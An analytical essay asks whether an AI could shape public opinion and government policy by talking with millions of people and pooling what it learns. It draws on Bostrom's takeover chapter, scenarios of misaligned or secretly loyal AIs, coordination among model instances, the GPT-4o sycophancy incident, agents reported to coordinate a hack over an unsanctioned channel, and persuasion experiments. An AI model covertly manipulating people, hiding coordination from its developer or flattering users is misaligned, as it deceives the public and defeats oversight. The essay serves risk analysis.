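# Could a highly capable AI influence many people at once by talking to them simultaneously and pooling what it learns?

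## The claim and its six premises

A company can run the same chatbot for a very large number of people at once, and some of them ask it about politics, the news or their work in government. Advertising, canvassing and broadcasting have always changed some opinions. Conversational AI adds a medium that can reply to people, and writers on advanced AI have asked what would happen if one very capable system used it to influence a whole society.

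The claim, in its strong form, is that a highly capable AI could talk with millions of people simultaneously, combine what they reveal, and use it to steer public opinion and government policy towards a chosen outcome. Suppose parliament is about to vote on a pension reform. On Tuesday morning the system talks with several hundred thousand voters and finds that early retirees object to one clause far more strongly than any poll has shown. At noon a ministry official asks it to check a draft amendment, and it suggests wording that exempts early retirees. In the afternoon it helps a journalist with background for an article and mentions the exemption as an overlooked story. By evening it starts its conversations with early retirees by telling them about the exemption. The system uses what it learns from all these conversations to plan its next steps, though each person sees only their own.

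### Terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including social ones. Fitch starts from much the same definition in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Today's chatbots run on model weights, the learned numbers that define an AI model, which an operator can copy exactly. Each running copy, called an instance, usually serves one conversation or task. An instance can process only the text in its context window, which contains the user's messages, its own replies, and whatever else the operator's software puts there. Two instances of one model therefore share abilities and habits, but neither can access the other's conversation unless something carries information between them. Pooling means combining information from separate conversations to guide later ones or a common plan. Post-training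 is the further training a developer gives a model, after it has learned from general text, to shape its behaviour. Personalisation means fitting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient.

Persuasion means changing a person's attitude, belief or action through communication, including by giving reasons that the person can inspect. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by deception. An AI persuades a voter if it shows her the budget line that would close her local clinic, but manipulates her if it invented that line. A later survey may record the same change of view in both cases, so measuring the change is not enough to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

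Researchers commonly measure persuasion by the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average attitude between people exposed to a message and a comparison group, here usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose 1,000 people talk with an AI that argues for a new railway, while 1,000 similar people talk with it about cooking. If the first group then rates the railway at 54 on average and the second at 50, the persuasive effect is 4 points. Everyone may have moved by 4 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 40 while the rest did not change. Nor does a 4-point effect mean that the AI won over 4 per cent of its audience, since someone who moved from 30 to 34 still opposes the railway.

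The effect is also distinct from reach, the number of people who receive and attend to a message. If the argument reaches one million adults in a country of forty million and moves them by the same 4 points, the national average rises by 0.1 points.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known source is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In its sixth chapter, Bostrom asks whether a superintelligent program could take control of the world if it tried. He names six tasks that would matter for the attempt and says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification (an AI improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

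Social manipulation covers social and psychological modelling of people, manipulation, and rhetorical persuasion. The term is broader than manipulation as defined above because it includes honest argument. Bostrom gives it three uses. An AI could recruit human supporters to gain access to outside resources. A "boxed" AI, confined by its makers to an isolated computer, could persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. An AI could also persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action, which is the use that matters most here.

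Bostrom counts social manipulation as a superpower when the AI's skill is high relative to that of other agents, including its rivals and the people it tries to influence. *Superintelligence 8* reports a stricter test for all six superpowers, that they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his book, Bostrom uses that wording for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, although he also concludes that at most one agent can hold any given superpower at a time. By either standard, an experiment in which a chatbot out-argues a paid campaigner would fall well short of showing the superpower.

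Mass persuasion plays a small part in the chapter. In Bostrom's takeover sequence the AI needs gatekeepers or helpers, and he thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete its covert preparations. He says a superintelligence might also hijack political processes or bias flows of information, but that these routes may be needlessly slow for a system able to build its own machinery.

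Two passages elsewhere in the book come closer to the claim. In the fifth chapter, Bostrom imagines a front-runner so far ahead in technology that it could persuade most people in other nations to support disarmament, and so get those nations to disarm, through a very well-designed propaganda campaign. In the third, he describes a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that every copy has whatever any of them learned in the past hour, provided they store their memories in a standard format. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* likewise lists running several instances and later merging their memories and conclusions among the abilities that an AI could have and people cannot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since applied the idea to business in his description of a fully automated firm.

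Bostrom expects some readers to imagine a superintelligence as a clever nerd, strong on facts and hopeless with people. He answers that a system good enough at improving itself could develop empathy and political judgement as it needed them. This addresses the stereotype but leaves open how much power such skills would bring. Bostrom argues that a fairly small growth of the human brain led to an enormous gain in power. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replies that a much larger growth earlier in evolution had no such result. On this view, a superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, without the enormous advantage in power that Bostrom expects.

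Davis undermines the direct inference from "far more intelligent" to "able to steer a country", so each step in between needs its own support. He does not show that a superintelligence would be bad at persuasion. A commenter on the post questioned whether general intelligence explains human success, since the decisive change may have been better storage and transmission of information. If so, pooling what an AI learns could matter more than brilliance in any single conversation.

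Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections* (2023), which Fortune (2023) also ran, came close to the full claim without assuming superintelligence. It imagines a campaign machine called Clogger whose only goal is to maximise a candidate's share of the vote. Clogger would converse with millions of voters over the course of a campaign, adapting its messages to each voter's earlier replies and to what it had learned about changing other people's minds. Some messages might have no political content. For instance, Clogger could send likely opponents material about sport or entertainment to bury the political messages they would otherwise notice.

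Later scenarios apply the idea to government. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), linked copies of a misaligned AI advise senior American officials. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), the AI is secretly loyal to a chief executive.

### The premises

Scenarios are persuasive partly because each event leads to the next, and a reader who accepts the opening may not notice how much each later step assumes. The strong claim rests on six premises.

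1. **One system can hold very many conversations and act in them as one.** Copying model weights yields the conversations. Acting as one asks for more: the instances must serve a common aim and not work at cross-purposes.

2. **Each conversation can move people.** There must be a persuasive effect on people as they are, including those who did not come to be persuaded, and it must last long enough to influence what they do.

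3. **Pooling adds power.** A system that combines what its instances learn must do better than the same number of instances that share nothing. Otherwise it amounts to a large staff of good talkers.

4. **Individual effects add up to public opinion, openly or unnoticed.** Opponents answer, friends disagree, and many people never attend to the message. On the other side of the ledger, an operator might also manufacture synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement that many accounts under common control produce.

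5. **Influence reaches lobbying and policy.** Governments can ignore a popular view and act on an unpopular one. The AI must therefore affect what officials decide, whether through voters and the press or by advising and lobbying the officials themselves.

6. **No check stops it.** Possible checks include courts, elections, regulators, journalists, rival AI systems, the developer's own monitoring and plain distrust.

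Many people first object at the sixth premise. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised the doubt in an interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Qureshi worries about AI concentrating power in few hands, but finds that such stories begin to feel like science fiction once someone spells out the details. Qureshi asked whether checks and balances would prevent such a concentration of power, and whether the story depends on extreme assumptions about how fast AI improves.

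If any of the six premises is false, the strong claim fails as stated. Without joint action, there is no common plan, and without pooling, the voters' complaints never shape the official's amendment. If no government acts on a large shift in opinion, policy stays the same. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and the six are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent.

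Independence is a poor assumption here, though. A system skilled enough to move most individuals would probably also be good at learning from pooled conversations and getting round safeguards. The chance that all six premises hold is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. This can be well above the figure that assumes independence, so ignoring the links between premises can make a claim with many of them look less likely than it is.

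Weaker claims need fewer premises, and some are still serious. The security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes the ways machines outperform people. Automated stock traders win by speed and Go programs by better strategy, while the worry about AI-controlled social media accounts is their scale. Schneier (2024) argues in *How AI Will Change Democracy* that millions of such accounts could change the nature of propaganda. No account would have to argue better than a person or learn from the others. This version needs the premises about many conversations, individual effects and their sum, but does not need the premise about pooling.

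Kastner weakens a different part of the claim. In a comment on his scenario, he tentatively suggests that an AI no better at politics than the best humans might already have a good chance of making the scenario happen, if it were extremely well informed about what every human actor wants and knows and could influence all of them in a coordinated way. In this version, each conversation may be no more impressive than one with a gifted politician, and the AI's influence comes mostly from pooling what it learns and coordinating what it does. A version limited to senior officials could also leave out public opinion. Clogger doesn't need lobbying, because its work ends on election day.

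Evidence against one version may therefore not count against another. If experiments showed that pooling added nothing, that would undermine Kastner's version but not Schneier's.

### Three kinds of agent

The claim also changes with the agent behind the influence. One possibility is a misaligned AI acting for itself, with goals that differ from those its developers meant to give it. It would need a goal that mass influence serves, and it would have to keep its instances working towards that goal without the developer noticing. An argument about persuasive power settles only what such an AI could do. Bostrom separates this from what a superintelligence would do, and discusses motivation in its own chapter.

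The case is simpler when a person or company directs the AI, because a human supplies the motive and the instances need only follow instructions. A campaign manager could order the voter conversations in the pension example, read the pooled results and decide what the official should hear. The people in charge would still have trouble keeping the operation secret, since employees may talk and investigators may demand records. But the developer's monitoring offers little protection if the developer is giving the orders.

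These two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. The AI Futures Project, which published Kastner's scenario, notes that a chief executive seizing power with a loyal AI would look basically the same as an AI exploiting the executive and turning on him later. The executive might not know which was happening.

The remaining case does not require a plan to influence people. A widely used assistant may have picked up an unintended slant from its training text or its post-training. For example, it might describe one party's tax plan in slightly warmer words than the other's. Every instance has the same weights, so the slant can appear in millions of conversations without any pooling or common plan, and even a small persuasive effect could matter if it reached enough people. Such an assistant would not tailor an amendment to what voters had told it that morning, and it would have no reason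 to hide its slant from an auditor who asked the same question about both tax plans. The developer could then try to remove the slant through further post-training, though people would first have to agree on what an even-handed answer looks like.

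## One system holding many conversations at once

Companies already use one model to hold a very large number of conversations, but those conversations may not serve a single aim, even though the model's weights are identical in each.

### How one model serves many people

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a computer uses the model's weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout, so a company can load identical copies onto thousands of machines and send each message to any machine with spare capacity.

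Each machine also handles many conversations in a batch. Moving the weights from memory to the processor takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single conversation, so the machine moves them once and does the arithmetic for many. Suppose that, for each token, moving the weights takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes a tenth of a millisecond per conversation. A machine serving one person produces about 50 tokens a second. If it serves a hundred people together, generating one token for each of them takes 30 milliseconds, so each person gets about 33 tokens a second and the machine produces about 3,300 in total.

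Batching does not mix the conversations. Each keeps its own context window, even if, in the pension example, the voter's conversation and the ministry official's share a processor for a fraction of a second.

An ordinary chatbot does nothing between messages. The software stores the transcript, and the next message may go to a different machine, which processes the transcript to generate a reply. Each instance is closer to a transcript plus a set of weights than to a program that keeps running. It does not keep processing a voter's complaint overnight unless other software restarts it.

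### How many conversations take place

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. At a press briefing on 2 December, the company said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 500 million by the end of March 2025, according to a table in IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

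Such figures are a poor measure of how much anyone talks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a person as active if they sent even one message, such as a request for a recipe, in the seven days before the start of the month. Other companies have audiences of similar size. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish report, gives about a billion monthly users each for Google's Gemini app and Meta AI, but cautions against comparing monthly counts with weekly ones.

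A weekly total also doesn't show how many conversations take place at the same moment. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Multiplying the messages per second by the seconds each reply takes gives the number of replies in progress at once.

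*OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, puts the fastest setting for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 300 tokens a second, up to eight times the standard speed. That implies a standard speed of roughly 40 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply takes about eight seconds. At the 2025 message rate, about 230,000 replies would be in progress at any moment. If people spend another minute reading each reply and typing the next message, about two million conversations would be under way at once. With 1.2 billion users writing as often as users did in 2025, the number would be closer to 3.4 million.

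So conversations with "millions of people simultaneously" probably happen already, at least if we count the time people spend reading and typing. But these people do not all talk to the same model, since OpenAI offers several. Also, someone who came for help with homework may not want to hear about pensions.

### What a million conversations cost

Developers charge other businesses by the token, with a higher price for the text a model produces than for the text it takes in. If a short conversation used 15,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 3,000 output tokens at $10 per million, the input and output would cost 3 cents each. One conversation would therefore cost about 6 cents, and a million would cost about $60,000.

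The token counts correspond to about ten exchanges in which the person types 30 tokens (about 20 words) and the AI replies with 300. Input exceeds output because the model processes the earlier conversation again at every turn, which also makes longer conversations disproportionately expensive. Doubling the exchanges to twenty triples the cost to about 19 cents, for about 63,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens. Operators can reduce the cost by storing the processed form of the earlier text.

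The cost also depends on the model. According to 赛博禅心, GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra in ability at a fifth of the price. A model five times as expensive as the one assumed here would raise the cost of a million short conversations to $300,000. Adding 2,000 tokens of instructions before every exchange, perhaps a summary of what other conversations have revealed, would cost another $40,000 per million conversations.

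Computing capacity would hardly limit such a campaign. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. A million of the short conversations would use 18 billion tokens, a little over a minute of that traffic.

People could do the same work for more money. A million ten-minute conversations take about 167,000 hours, which at $20 an hour costs $3.3 million, excluding recruitment and training. A national campaign might be able to afford that, but a local pressure group that could not might still be able to raise $60,000. Cheap conversation therefore increases the number of groups that could attempt mass persuasion more than it increases what a rich government can do.

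Neither sum includes the cost of finding people willing to talk. An outside campaign would have to advertise or send unsolicited messages, which many recipients would ignore. The developer of a popular assistant already has users who start conversations themselves.

### When many instances are one agent

An AI system holding a million conversations might count as one agent or as a million, and everyday ideas about individuals do not settle which. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares AI systems with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. Pando seems like many trees because felling one trunk leaves the rest standing, but like one tree because the trunks share roots.

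Kulveit suggests that the individual in an AI system could be the AI in a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. He thinks developers could also train a different model to take on an existing AI character fairly faithfully, so the character might outlast its original weights.

Courts face a practical form of this problem when they must establish which AI caused a harm. One set of weights might support many agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also point out that even today a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models, each with its own weights.

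The strong claim depends less on the label than on what the instances can do together. They may share a disposition, exchange messages or follow a common plan. One way to tell these apart is to change what happens in one conversation and look for effects in the others. Suppose the official in the pension example rejects the suggested amendment. If the instances share only a disposition, the other conversations don't change. If they exchange messages, news of the rejection can reach the other instances. If they also follow a common plan, the other instances make up for the setback, for instance by giving the journalist more material about early retirees.

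### A crowd of silent twins

Suppose ten thousand genetically identical people were raised in the same way but live in different towns and have never spoken to one another. Each goes to a council meeting and argues against a new dam because it would harm the fish. A reporter who compared the speeches would suspect an organised campaign, although there wasn't one. The speeches might well affect national policy. But if one speaker discovers that the councillors care mostly about flood insurance, the others won't find out, so they will keep arguing about the fish.

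On one definition, the twins are a single agent. Beren (2026), in a blog post labelled wildly speculative, defines an agent as a policy, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions. Beren counts two copies with the same policy as effectively the same agent, even though different histories may lead them to act differently, but grants that this may not be the best view of individuality. The definition works well for predicting what any copy would do in a given situation. It is less useful for the pension example, where the differences in history matter. The instance advising the official needs to know what early retirees said that morning, and it cannot learn this just by having the same policy as the instance that talked to them.

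Some coordination is possible even without communication. Kulveit argues that systems with similar training could act together if each predicts that the others will behave as it does. One version of the argument uses evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. A twin who thinks a single speech would have too little effect to be worth an evening still has a reason to give it if her choice is good evidence of what all ten thousand will choose. The twins could also divide the work if each independently arrived at the same rule, such as talking about fishing on the coast and farmland inland.

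This kind of coordination can use only what each twin already knows. It also fails if the twins misjudge how alike they are, and instances of one model may be less alike than their identical weights suggest. Kulveit himself warns that people tend to overestimate how coherent and goal-directed AI systems are, since their behaviour depends heavily on context. An instance reading a voter's long complaint about her pension and another reading an official's draft law could form quite different ideas of what they should be doing.

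Kulveit's case for silent coordination is mostly an argument from analogy. He includes some short stories he asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write, including one about separate assistants that nudge researchers towards the same conclusion without communicating. He offers the stories as some evidence that models can think this way, and anticipates the objection that his prompts were already full of speculation about AI identity. He guesses that experiments could already demonstrate some of these abilities. Until someone runs such experiments on political conversations, a silent conspiracy among instances remains possible but has little direct evidence.

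### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

There is much better evidence that a shared disposition can alter a vast number of conversations without any plan. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

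OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places in every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement,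 which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the user results. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

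ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If they wrote as often as users did that summer, they sent about 1.8 billion messages a day. At that rate, the flattering version could have answered a few billion messages before OpenAI changed the system prompt, although some users would have chosen other models.

A sycophantic assistant, though, tells both supporters and opponents of the pension reform that they are right. Both groups may become more confident while average national opinion stays the same. A shared disposition moves the average only if it favours the same side in most conversations, as a slant towards one party's tax plan would.

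The episode is also weak evidence that people would catch such a slant. Users noticed the sycophancy within days because it was blatant and so many of them encountered it at once. Pre-release tests had missed it, and user ratings had probably helped cause it. A milder slant that users liked might draw few complaints and could even earn good ratings.

### Messages and common plans

Developers can let instances of an AI message each other, which ordinary chatbots can't do. Agents may also communicate without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

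Consumer products are also moving away from the isolated chat. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which run continuously and act without waiting for a message. Mediasat reports that each has its own cloud computer for web tasks and will soon get its own email address. An agent with an email address could write to another user's agent as easily as to a person. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI built dots to coordinate across users, but once dots have email, keeping their conversations separate would depend more on rules and monitoring than on their having no way to contact each other.

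Instances that exchange messages don't necessarily share an aim, since they may be bargaining for rival companies. Kulveit suspects, though, that copies would find it hard to truly oppose each other. He invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fence. Neither hand can surprise the other, so the fight turns into choreography or chaos. A commenter on his post adds that a model trained to split large tasks among copies of itself might learn to act as part of a larger agent, and might keep doing so even when someone sets the copies against each other. The analogy may exaggerate how well instances can anticipate one another, because human hands share a brain, while instances share only weights and whatever text they receive.

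Instances can also follow a common plan without exchanging messages if the operator puts the same instructions into every conversation. OpenAI did this for a benign purpose when it changed the system prompt in April 2025, and it did not have to retrain the model first. By the following morning, a campaign manager with the same access could have every instance raising the early-retirement exemption. For the plan to change in response to what voters say in the meantime, someone or something must also report their answers back.

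A misaligned AI acting for itself would not have this access by default. It would have to gain control of the instructions, open a channel that the developer does not notice, or rely on every instance arriving at the same plan independently. In the last case, no instance could find out whether the others were acting on the plan too.

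## How far one conversation can change a person's view

The second premise of the strong claim is that each conversation can change a person's view. Researchers have good evidence that one text conversation with a present-day AI changes what many people say they think, by more than an expert human can. They have also found that most of the change disappears within a year. They know much less about whether it changes what people do, or how well the AI would persuade people who never agreed to talk to it.

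### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. They released a first version in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The revised title is more accurate because it limits the claim to text, and none of the experiments involved speech, video or meeting in person.

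In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. Human and AI persuaders argued for the same positions to different participants, and the researchers compared how much each changed participants' agreement.

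The least skilled human persuaders were 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four former world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

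| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, so the debaters achieved roughly two-thirds of its effect before coaching. To check whether any individuals matched the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person moved people by 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points.

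Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human. Someone who starts just below the middle of the scale can cross it with a small change of mind, so these figures do not measure how many committed opponents changed sides.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment tested whether coaching would make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their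 persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

The same experiment tested an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. The debaters had originally taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. It tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

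In text, the AI has a real advantage over the debaters, even if it comes from quantity. This result doesn't suggest that its arguments were better word for word, and it needed more messages to get the same effect, averaging 6.4 exchanges per conversation to the debaters' 4.7. But an operator who wants to persuade people has no reason to slow the AI down, and people cannot speed up by a factor of a hundred.

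An AI's advantage over a person could shrink in speech. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and people speak far faster than they type, so an AI on the telephone would lose much of its advantage in the number of words it can deliver. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question open. They note that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in person, but also that recent experiments found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages.

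The interface also slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign office would let its staff paste in prepared answers. The experiments do not show how much of the AI's lead would remain against canvassers who had many good prepared answers.

### Conversations about candidates

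People may defend a preference for a presidential candidate more stubbornly than a view on a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the researchers recruited 2,306 citizens for the American experiment before the 2024 election. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) explains that the conversation had three rounds of messages, and that the researchers told the chatbot to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

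Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Those shifts are about four times as large as earlier experiments found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Chatbots had a weaker effect when they argued for a candidate the participant already favoured, probably because supporters had less room to move.

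The researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland. In Canada, more than 1,500 voters talked with a chatbot that argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in the week before the federal election of April 2025, according to Science in Poland. The Polish experiment had more than 2,100 participants and ran in the two weeks before the presidential election of May 2025. In both countries, the chatbots moved people's ratings of the candidates by about ten points on average, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The effect also reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

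The American shift may have been small because voters had already heard most of the arguments about Trump, whereas few people in Massachusetts probably had a settled view on psychedelics. The British experiments partly fit this explanation, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But familiarity alone does not explain the small American shift, because Canadians and Poles had also lived through a national campaign and their views moved about three times as far.

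David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the findings go against the common belief that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics. He seems to be right about Canada and Poland. But in the United States, most people who moved 3.9 points towards Harris had become slightly less enthusiastic Trump voters.

### Some models persuade better than others

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, so their figures are percentage points of people,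 not points on the 0 to 100 scale.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6 per cent of people. A technical fault left the video for that issue blank, so Chen and colleagues used the human result from an earlier study, which was 5.9 after they adjusted it for differences between the participants.

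The comparison can help a campaign choose between the two methods, but it does not show that the AI argued better than the people in the video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven exchanges and 614 words from the chatbot. A longer video might have narrowed the gap.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot had to argue against what the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error overlap, so this order alone would be weak evidence of a real difference, but the four companies ranked in much the same order in the first experiment. A Claude model also did best in the British experiments.

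The two research groups disagree about how to instruct the AI. In a 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and other colleagues had compared eight instructions and found that the most persuasive one told the model to provide information. Chen and colleagues compared that instruction with a plain request to persuade and found no clear difference across all models. The instruction reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points and that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0, while Gemini 3's fell slightly. It increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and that of Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7.

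The evidence is stronger for the losses in OpenAI's models than for the gains in the others, which are small relative to their margins of error. If the losses also occur in later models, the British experiments may have understated what some of the AI systems could do, because the researchers gave every model the information instruction in the first three experiments.

### Why the AI persuades

The leading explanation is that the AI quickly delivers many relevant claims. In the British experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the handicapped AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, and found that the average number of claims statistically accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer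 detect any advantage for AI over humans.

Participants' ratings also support this. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7 points, and their enjoyment fell by about 6. They also rated the slower AI as more human-like. If warmth explained the AI's success, we would expect a different pattern.

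The Canadian experiment adds some support. Science in Poland reports that the chatbot's effect dropped by more than half when Lin and colleagues stopped it from citing facts and data. Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may also make it worse in other ways, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop.

Earlier work also gives little reason to think that the back-and-forth itself is what persuades people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. On that evidence, much of a chatbot's persuasive effect could come from the information it gives, and a well-made leaflet with the same content might do nearly as well. But the study used older models, and a leaflet cannot answer a reader's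 particular doubts.

The claim count may not be the full explanation. The handicap changed message length, delay and the number of claims at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The 89 per cent figure describes 13 group averages, and those groups differed in many ways besides how much information they gave.

The tie with the coached debaters is also hard for the theory to explain. The researchers report that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The handicapped AI made about 12. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points to the AI's effect. If claims worked equally well for everyone, the handicapped AI's 12 claims should have put it three or four points ahead of the debaters. They tied, so the debaters either got more from each claim or also persuaded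 people in some other way.

Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Conversations that relied more heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Calls to action, such as a suggestion that the participant contact a state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, and GPT-5 used them unusually often when given the plain instruction. In Lin and colleagues' data, however, explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies.

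Neither analysis establishes causation. A chatbot may suggest writing to a representative because the person has already started to agree, which would make calls to action look more effective than they are. A rating for named sources and numbers also differs from a count of claims, since a model can make ten factual claims without naming a source.

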